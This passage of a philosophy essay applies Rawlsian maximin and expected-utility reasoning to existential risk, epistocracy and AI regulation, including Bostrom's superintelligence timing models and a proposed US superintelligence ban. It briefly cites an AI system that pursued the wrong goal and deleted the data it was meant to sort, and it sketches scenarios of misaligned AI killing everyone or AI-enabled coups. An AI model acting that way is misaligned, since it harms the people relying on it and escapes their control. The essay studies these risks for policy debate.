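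That record shows only that existing democracies have done badly. Porter and Gibbons refuse to judge undemocratic systems by existing ones, most of which are authoritarian, because better ones may be possible. By the same reasoning, democracy should not be judged by the forms already tried.

### Informed crowds and reformed parliaments

Some philosophers think that a large group of voters can make good decisions even if its members know very little. Their best-known argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 51% chance of finding it. In a group of 1,001 voters, the majority will be right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,001, about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority in the larger group will be right about 2% of the time.

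Porter and Gibbons think that voters are often less than 50% likely to be right, because some evidence suggests that they make systematic mistakes about politics and economics. They add that a policy on existential risk is usually not on the ballot. They respond similarly to two other arguments. Large, varied groups can outperform small groups of experts, but only if their members are competent enough. Voters can save effort by following a party or newspaper they trust, but many lack the knowledge to choose a trustworthy one.

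Democracies could also change their institutions. In a report for the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues find a short-term bias in many political systems and describe possible remedies, including constitutional provisions for future generations and independent oversight bodies. Porter and Gibbons doubt that such reforms are enough, because voters who care about the distant future may still choose bad policies out of ignorance. They reject quotas for young legislators and extra votes for young citizens partly because these measures would themselves violate equal political liberty.

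They are more hopeful about chambers of randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts and have time to deliberate. *Democratic resilience* reports some evidence for this. A 2023 compilation of results from citizens' assemblies on climate change in the European Union found that the assemblies generally recommended much stricter measures than their governments had adopted. Porter and Gibbons object that these chambers usually only give advice, and that a chamber which screened out the most ignorant citizens might do better still.

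But random selection keeps political liberty equal if everyone has the same chance of serving, even without elections. Rawls allows a less extensive liberty when this strengthens the total system of liberties, so he might be able to accept some forms of lottocracy without giving up equality. The parties would have to drop equal political liberty only for a system like epistocracy, which gives more knowledgeable citizens more power.

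Gregory and Maheshwari doubt that reform can stop short of replacing democracy. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that a body able to protect the far future would have to be permanent, run by experts and shielded from angry voters. One of their examples is a constitutional rule requiring a 90% majority to change AI safety protocols. If 85% of citizens in 2075 thought the protocols were mistaken and voted to change them, they would still lose. Gregory and Maheshwari accept that survival might justify this loss of control, but they don't think people should call the result democratic.

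The essay also raises a difficulty for experimentalists. An experiment is useful only if people can stop it when it goes wrong, but an institution built to resist short-term pressure has to be hard to stop.

Fritsch gives a more hopeful account of democracy in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*. He thinks that democracy essentially involves taking turns at ruling, and that this commits democrats to leaving later generations a fair turn. This is a good reason for democrats to care about the future, but it doesn't show that voters will.

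### The record of democracies

Climate policy and the COVID-19 pandemic provide some evidence about how governments handle large, complicated dangers. Porter and Gibbons think most democracies handled COVID-19 badly, and that most other countries would also have been badly prepared for a much deadlier disease. On climate change they cite Stefan Wurster, who argued in 2013 that democracies do better, if at all, only on environmental problems that are local and technically easy to solve. Existential risks are neither local nor technically easy to solve.

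Democracies had much higher official death tolls than autocracies during the pandemic, mostly because autocracies underreported their deaths. Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, found this by comparing official tolls in up to 175 countries with excess mortality, an estimate of how many more people died than in normal times. Turkmenistan, for example, had not admitted to a single case almost two years into the pandemic. Researchers writing for Transforming Society had found fewer deaths per person in autocracies up to September 2020, even after allowing for signs of misreporting, but Knutsen and Kolvani used a better measure.

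Overall, democracies had neither clearly more nor clearly fewer excess deaths than other countries. Among countries whose governments could carry out their policies, democracies had fewer excess deaths. This is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on what governments chose to report. Secrecy may also matter more in a pandemic that could kill everyone, since other countries would lose time they needed to prepare.

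Democracies also do better in longer records. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) covers more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. It measures how far governments served their citizens' long-term interests, using outcomes in areas such as health and education and signs of careful decision-making. Democracies scored higher in every decade, by more than 0.85 of a standard deviation even after adjusting for other differences between countries. Millemaci and colleagues cannot rule out that some unmeasured difference explains part of this gap.

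They also tested the idea that autocracy is a gamble that sometimes produces an unusually farsighted ruler. Economic growth does vary more among autocracies than among democracies, with more miracles and more disasters. But the measure of long-term government showed no such pattern. The share of democracies reaching any given score was at least as large as the share of autocracies. Singapore scored well, but an autocracy like that is hard to find and even harder to choose in advance.

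None of these studies includes a liberal epistocracy, because no country has one. Porter and Gibbons are right that democracy could outperform every existing dictatorship and still do worse than a system nobody has tried. They also suggest that liberal institutions such as the rule of law, rather than elections, may explain why countries are peaceful and prosperous. But if past results are such weak evidence about untried systems, the parties have no evidence that such systems are safe.

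There is at least a theoretical reason to expect elections to help. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on "selectorate theory", which explains what leaders do by how many people's support they need. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If the support of 1,000 generals and officials is enough, the leader can give each of them $1 million. A leader who needs the support of 50 million voters can give them only $20 each, and would do better to spend the money on something that benefits everyone, such as roads or disease control.

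Preventing extinction benefits everyone, so democratic leaders should be more willing to pay for it. If only the best-informed tenth of the electorate could vote, the leader would need 5 million supporters and could give each of them $200, so the incentive to prevent extinction would be weaker but still substantial. But the theory has an obvious gap, because a leader wins no support by preventing a catastrophe that voters have never heard of, so voters' ignorance is again a problem.

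### Doubt and the worst case

There seems to be no published reply to Porter and Gibbons, and Lingnan University's page for their article lists only two citations. On a related subject, Piroli and Ali (2025) argue in *Climate Change and Future Generations* that climate change threatens both the stability of future political institutions and the conditions that make justice possible. If preventing a catastrophe is partly meant to preserve just institutions, the parties would want a strong reason before giving up one of them.

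The doubt that Porter and Gibbons offer is a weaker reason than it first appears. Suppose democracy carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, and an untried system carries a risk of either 5% or 25%, with an even chance of each. The parties should doubt whether democracy is safer. But the average risk under the untried system is 15%, so if they had to choose one system for the whole century, they should choose democracy.

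Experimentalists could answer that nobody has to choose for a whole century. If a short trial reliably showed which figure was correct, a society could keep the new system at 5% and otherwise return to democracy at 10%, making its average risk 7.5%. But the trial might also give the new rulers a chance to stay in power for good. The trial would still be worth holding if that added one percentage point to the risk, for a total of 8.5%, but not if it added three, because the total of 10.5% would exceed democracy's 10%.

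A trial is unlikely to be so informative. Porter and Gibbons admit that people can judge a system's ability to prevent extinction only indirectly, by how it handles other long-term problems. A council could manage pensions and flood defences well for twenty years and still miss a threat that would kill everyone.

Maximin again produces a tie. Parties who assumed the worst about unknown probabilities would keep democracy if they knew its extinction risk was 10%, but not if the risk could be as high as 40%. In any case, the parties have to compare how badly each option could go, which Porter and Gibbons don't do.

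The argument rules out the obvious worst case by definition, since it would permit only systems that respect every other liberty. But a system that respects those liberties at first might later stop doing so. Gibbons, in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, describes the common objection that politicians in charge of such a system would give extra power to their own supporters and call them knowledgeable. For example, a government that sets a test for voters could choose questions its opponents are likely to fail, and without votes, those opponents would lack the easiest way to regain them.

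Porter and Gibbons say in a footnote that citizens would accept unequal votes because this inequality has no downside. The difference principle would still apply, so a society could permit the inequality only if it benefited everyone. But somebody has to decide whether it does, and the people with the most reason to object would have the least power. Rawls thought the vote matters largely because it protects other liberties. If so, a charter that keeps those liberties but removes an equal vote removes part of their protection.

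Barrett and Schmidt think societies may improve their institutions most reliably by experimenting and learning, since nobody can design the best ones in advance. They also take seriously the fear that AI surveillance and longer lifespans could let a dictator hold power for a very long time.

Elections help with this danger even when voters are ignorant. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters don't have to know which policy is best, only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. This is a good answer to worries about ordinary bad government, and it matters more if rulers are getting harder to remove. It doesn't answer the worry about extinction, because nobody would be left to vote. So the case for democracy is much stronger against tyranny than against extinction, and a party's view of it will depend on which they think is more likely.

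### Being told that one's vote counts for less

Rawls thought equal citizenship gives people a secure basis for self-respect, whatever their income. Porter and Gibbons don't weigh this benefit, but they argue that unequal votes need not deny anyone's equal moral status. For Rawls, people are equals because they all have the moral powers to a minimum degree, and someone can meet that minimum while knowing little about preventing pandemics. Porter and Gibbons compare unequal votes with judicial review, which gives judges a power that other citizens lack without implying that those citizens are inferior.

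The comparison suits some systems better than others. A judge holds an office with special duties, and most people have never expected to interpret the constitution, but nearly everyone in a democracy expects to vote. If a person fails a test and gets one vote while their neighbours get three, the state has publicly rated their judgement as poor. Not being chosen in a lottery implies nothing about a person's judgement. The objection from self-respect is therefore strong against epistocracy but very weak against choosing legislators at random.

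*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a related worry about letting a superintelligent AI shape political decisions. Citizens would feel unqualified to disagree with it, so they would defer blindly and stop seeing themselves as people whose claims count. The same could happen, to a lesser degree, to citizens who had to defer to a well-informed minority.

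Still, other goods can outweigh self-respect. Most people would probably accept the insult of unequal votes if it were certain to halve a one-in-six risk of extinction, but probably not if it would only cut the risk from 16.7% to 16.6%, or might have no effect. Porter and Gibbons don't estimate the reduction, and by their own account nobody could yet.

### Risks that people dispute

Porter and Gibbons mention AI with the wrong goals as an example of a danger that may not be an existential risk. They think the parties can leave it out, because asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are uncontroversial and enough for the argument.

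Leaving out AI lowers the risk estimate considerably. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI alone at about one in ten. His estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war were about one in thirty and one in a thousand, which together come to roughly 3.4%. That is still within a factor of ten of one in six, so the argument holds by its own standard. But it then gives the parties no reason to change their political system because of AI in particular, at least until that danger is well enough established for them to know about it behind the veil.

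Climate change shows how hard it is to say which claims are uncontroversial, since even people who know far more than most voters disagree about its risks. McLaughlin reports that Ord finds it difficult to see how even 13°C of warming could directly threaten human survival, while a number of climate scientists think that similar claims by the philosopher William MacAskill are badly mistaken.

Disagreement among experts also complicates epistocracy, because a government that wanted to give extra votes to people who understood the danger from AI would first have to decide which experts understood it. In *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, Gibbons discusses critics who say that politically knowledgeable people may have other characteristics that make their decisions worse. *Democratising Risk* applies a similar concern to people who study existential risk, warning that they could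 recommend responses that do more harm than good, and calls for more democratic judgement about these risks.

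## 2023 to 2026: whether Rawls's conditions for maximin hold for AI

Porter and Gibbons left AI out of their argument because people dispute how dangerous it is. Tokson, a law professor, treats the same uncertainty as a reason to act. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he argues that lawmakers should follow maximin when a technology might cause a catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds, and he considers AI a prime example. But Rawls would use maximin only if probabilities are unreliable, gains above a secure minimum matter little, and the rejected options could have intolerable outcomes. AI meets these conditions only in part, and how well it meets them depends on the precaution.

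### How likely extinction is

Most estimates come from asking people who work on AI. Tokson cites a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or an equivalent outcome at 10% or more. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median was 5% for some wordings and 10% for another.

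Some people put the risk much higher. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published a book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2025, as almost certain that it would be a disaster. In September 2026 Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. All three want a ban, so their views show the range of opinion but not how common such views are.

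These people are not all estimating the same thing. Grace asked respondents about permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and a party might think disempowerment much better than extinction, or even worse than it. Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while a survey respondent may doubt that anyone will. A survey from 2023 may also be a poor guide to AI in late 2026. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

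*AI Snake Oil*, written by computer scientists, argues that people who disagree this much have no usable probabilities, because extinction caused by AI would be so unlike any earlier event that history is no guide. Tokson replies that people can break the risk into parts, and that each part has precedents. AI already outperforms people at chess and many other narrow tasks. Existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal; for example, one that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all. Humans and invasive animals have driven less capable species to extinction.

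Suppose someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 80%, the chance that it would be misaligned with human interests at 50%, and the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone at 25%. The overall risk of extinction is then 10%. If each figure were ten percentage points lower, the risk would be about 4%, and if each were ten points higher, about 19%. This method gives a rough range, though a sceptic could reasonably start with much lower figures.

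This reply makes it harder for Tokson to defend maximin. Rawls's condition that probabilities are unreliable holds less clearly if people can estimate the risk even roughly than if they know nothing about it. A 10% chance of extinction is also a strong reason for precautions under ordinary expected utility, so Tokson doesn't need maximin to argue for them.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think that nobody can list everything AI might do, so the uncertainty is about more than probabilities. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and has to find out how often a new drug causes it, whereas AI might cause harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism.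 In one exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

This procedure could replace some vague fears with estimates, and Carpenter and colleagues expect it to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But maximin doesn't require a complete list of disasters, because the parties can recognise extinction as one of the worst outcomes without knowing how AI would cause it.

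Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, denies that policymakers can lack probabilities altogether. Like Harsanyi, he argues that any choice, including doing nothing, implies a view of the odds. He accepts that people estimate probabilities badly, but thinks they should improve their estimates rather than rely on precautionary rules of thumb, which suffer from the same biases.

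Sunstein's answer to Friedman also applies here, since people can act as if a risk were small without knowing that it is. The parties behind the veil probably have some information about the risk but no precise figure. They know that informed people take the risk seriously and disagree about its size. If they conclude only that *p* lies between 5% and 50%, expected utility doesn't settle the choice between the two charters. They could still choose a precaution that restricted freedom very little and clearly reduced the risk, but they would need to know how much it reduced the risk, which the surveys don't cover.

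### What people would give up

Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum seems easy to meet if AI only promises more wealth to societies that are already prosperous. It is harder to meet if AI also promises medical advances, because someone dying of cancer hasn't reached that minimum.

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He counts only people alive today, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, and leaves the loss of future generations for another paper.

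His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy rises when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how long people would live after a successful launch. It also depends on their attitude to risk, so the table adds a column for a cautious chooser who uses Buchak's formula with *r*(*x*) = *x*². For simplicity, everyone lives for exactly the stated number of years unless the launch kills them.

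| Years of life left if AI goes well | Highest acceptable risk when maximising expected years | Highest acceptable risk for the cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 83% |
| 60 | 33% | 18% |
| 45 | 11% | 6% |

The cautious chooser still accepts an 83% risk of death for a chance to live 1,400 years, which most people would surely refuse. Someone who maximises expected years would also accept a coin toss between death and slightly more than twice their remaining lifespan. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take such a bet, and his later models give extra years less value as life gets longer.

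Those models also include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Bostrom's basic formula then puts the best launch time about nine years away, when the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year whom an earlier launch could have saved. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

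The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At 0.8%, the best delay is about 19 years and the risk at launch is about 6%. A constant 0.8% understates later deaths, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the case for hurrying is weaker than the original figures suggest.

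What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view resembles Rawls's condition about gains. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but living much beyond 70 adds little. Someone who holds this view has much less to gain from superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that they should prefer a significantly later launch. He rejects the view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value being alive, but it doesn't show how much risk anyone would take for another thousand years.

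Concern for the worst-off can also favour launching AI sooner. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and are less able to wait for a safer one, so a society that gave them priority should launch earlier than one that weighed everyone's interests equally. This comes close to using Rawls's concern for the least advantaged as an argument against caution, though the difference principle distributes social goods and not years of life. The maximin rule does not clearly favour launching or waiting, because the worst position is much the same either way. A party who might be anyone could be a small child killed by AI after a launch, or one who dies of an illness that AI would have cured.

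In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and what people alive today want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

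The objection about future generations has less force in the original position, because Rawls's parties don't represent people who will never exist. The objection about consent has more force there, because the veil is meant to identify terms that everyone could accept, and a person who dies in a failed launch gets nothing from the expected years that other people might have gained. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, as long as the other 3% lived for 1,400. Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person applies fully to this case.

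Bostrom doesn't endorse that launch, and then considers how the gains and losses would be distributed. A commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the online version of the paper, accuses it of assuming away nearly all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view and is worth working out separately.

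People would give up a lot by forgoing superintelligence if it would cure most diseases. Even a pause would be a large loss if it delayed those cures, though a permanent ban would be far worse. The loss would be much smaller if specialised AI could provide the same treatments. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapies from less advanced AI could make it sensible to wait much longer.

### Catastrophes on both sides

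AI could lead to tyranny as well as extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes how artificial general intelligence could settle who holds power for an extremely long time. One example is an immortal dictator of a stable world government. Even with that much time, a dictator could learn what is right and not care, or could deliberately avoid learning it to keep their present aims.

The same work gives an example of a harmful precaution. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. A rule based only on extinction risk would still recommend accepting it.

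Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause on AI could go wrong. Combining his list with the dangers of unrestricted development gives the following picture:

| Policy | A route to extinction | A route to permanent tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | A misaligned AI kills everyone | A company, government or leader uses AI to take permanent control |
| A pause in one country | Development moves to less careful countries | An exemption for the armed forces makes an AI-assisted coup easier |
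| An international ban | Some governments cheat and develop AI secretly | The body that enforces the ban becomes a global dictatorship |

These dangers are not equally likely. For example, a country could pause without exempting its armed forces. But none of the policies rules out either catastrophe. Manson had similarly argued that a precaution may itself be catastrophic. AI therefore more than meets Rawls's condition about intolerable outcomes, because every available policy has an intolerable worst outcome.

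### Tokson's case and Phillips-Robins's reply

Tokson says that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but maximin doesn't require it. As Bostrom objected in 2002, if no policy can rule out extinction, maximin ignores how likely it is.

Phillips-Robins makes the same objection about pandemics. He adds that a looser rule that requires some precaution would still leave a policymaker to decide which precaution to take and how much to spend on it.

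Limiting maximin to cases without probabilities doesn't fully solve this problem. Phillips-Robins reports an argument by the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule that in such cases it is just as rational to choose the option with the best possible outcome. Under that rule, people should probably build superintelligence as soon as possible. A defender of maximin could reasonably answer that losing everything matters more than gaining centuries of life, but that answer relies on a judgement about gains and losses, which is what people dispute in Bostrom's case.

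Regulators can reject maximin and still regulate AI strictly. Phillips-Robins wants government agencies to estimate costs and benefits, and cites Richard Posner's estimate that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. On that figure, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $600 billion. He warns against relying on the numbers alone, because a tiny and badly supported chance of preventing extinction could then justify almost any expense. He thinks agencies should also be able to explain in words why a precaution is likely to work.

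One can therefore reach Tokson's practical conclusion without his decision rule. He supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Someone following Phillips-Robins's approach could also have supported the bill if they thought the risk was 5% and the requirements would reduce it noticeably.

### What the precautions restrict

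AI safety conflicts with the priority of liberty much less than it appears to, because limits on computing power and training mainly affect what companies may build, buy and own, which Rawls left outside the basic liberties. A Senate bill from March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would stop such construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. This might be bad economic policy, but it wouldn't take away anyone's vote, religion or freedom of speech.

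Limits on publication and private communication are more serious. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into better AI algorithms as well as the most advanced AI itself. A government could enforce a limit on very large data centres by inspecting a fairly small number of buildings, but to stop people sharing algorithms it might have to censor scientific papers or read private messages. Some of these limits might count as regulation in Rawls's sense if the law covered only technical instructions and left people free to discuss AI policy. Searching everyone's messages would be much harder to justify, since it would threaten political discussion too.

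Suspending elections, or giving an unaccountable authority control of AI, would put the political liberties at risk and make permanent tyranny more likely.

A precaution can move from one of these groups to another as technology changes. Bostrom imagines a pause that lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware. Enforcing a rule that once required inspections of data centres might then require searches of private homes.

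### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American politicians Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill would stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. This combines the fear of concentrated power with the fear of losing control to AI. The bill hasn't become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

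*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban AI systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, as well as any system able to work out and execute a way of wiping out humanity or stripping it of power. It would also put a pause on developing advanced AI, which a summary of the bill defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

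The limit on training and the charters mainly restrict business, so they don't conflict with the priority of liberty. A defender of Rawls would still have to ask whether they would benefit the least advantaged, who might lose medical treatments or gain protection from unemployment. The permanent ban is harder to defend on those grounds than the pause, because it would give up forever whatever benefits only superintelligence could provide.

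The bill's criminal provisions bear more directly on the basic liberties. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, defined in the bill as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would ban existing AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and the penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

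This vagueness matters to a follower of Rawls because Rawls included the rule of law in his account of liberty. In *A Theory of Justice* he argued that if criminal laws are vague, people cannot tell what they are free to do. A programmer who has to guess whether a system "could lead to" superintelligence has the same problem. Congress could fix it by narrowing the definition while keeping the ban. A penalty for recklessness is also less harsh than the one Rawls accepted for people who didn't know about weapons hidden in their houses, though 20 years is a long sentence.

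A ban on possessing such systems would mostly affect companies if only they could run them, but it could justify searching personal computers if the systems became small enough to run there. People might also come to depend on AI so much for reading and research that the ban would restrict their freedom of thought. Rawls didn't consider this possibility, which would depend on how many other sources of information people still had.

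An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes the proposed department, which would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. An independent board of experts would advise it, and the United States would seek international agreements against superintelligence. None of these provisions suspends elections, and the department would be part of the Cabinet and answer to an elected president, unlike the unaccountable authority that defenders of liberty fear.

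The pause has no fixed end date. A president could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, or end it early by approving weak rules. The pause would be less likely to become permanent by accident if it expired on a set date unless Congress renewed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could be much narrower than the original, but it would still need to define the term clearly. According to Reason, the original bill uses the term once without defining it.

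### How the three sides might judge these measures

Harsanyi, Rawls and his defenders, and Porter and Gibbons didn't write about this bill, so how they would judge such measures has to be inferred from their arguments. Harsanyi would compare expected utilities. The next table extends the charter example by assuming a loss of freedom for each group of measures. It also assumes that each group would leave a 2% risk of extinction, and keeps the values of 100 for free survival, 10 for tyranny and 0 for extinction.

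| Measures | Assumed value of surviving under them | Assumed chance of permanent tyranny | *p* above which Harsanyi's rule favours them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power and training | 99 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Limits on publication and private communication | 90 | 2% | 13.4% |
| Suspended elections or unaccountable control | 80 | 10% | 28.6% |

With *p* at 5%, Harsanyi's rule would favour only the limits on computing power and training. With *p* at 20%, it would also favour limits on publication over doing nothing, but limits on computing power would still score higher because they achieve the same safety while sacrificing less. If limits on computing power left a 15% risk of extinction instead of 2%, they would score only 84.2, below the 86.6 for limits on publication. Harsanyi would therefore want evidence about how well each measure works, and he wouldn't rule out any of them in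 principle.

A defender of the priority of liberty would probably accept limits on computing power if they were fair and clearly set out in law. They might accept a narrow ban on publishing dangerous instructions, but not the routine reading of private messages or a ban on arguing about AI. In his later work on the basic liberties, Rawls allowed restrictions on political speech only in a constitutional crisis, when free institutions could no longer act to preserve themselves. A disputed forecast about AI wouldn't meet that standard. The defender would object most strongly to suspending elections, especially if limits on data centres hadn't been tried.

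Porter and Gibbons's argument concerns equal political liberty, so it would give them no special reason to oppose limits on computing power. Their proposed principles keep freedom of speech, so they would probably start by opposing censorship. But they allow that the parties might reject other requirements of justice that made extinction harder to prevent, possibly including some protections for publication. They would reject a dictatorship that suspended elections and ignored people's other rights. Once the danger was less disputed, they might permit a society to try giving more political power to people who understood AI, as long as it respected everyone's other liberties.
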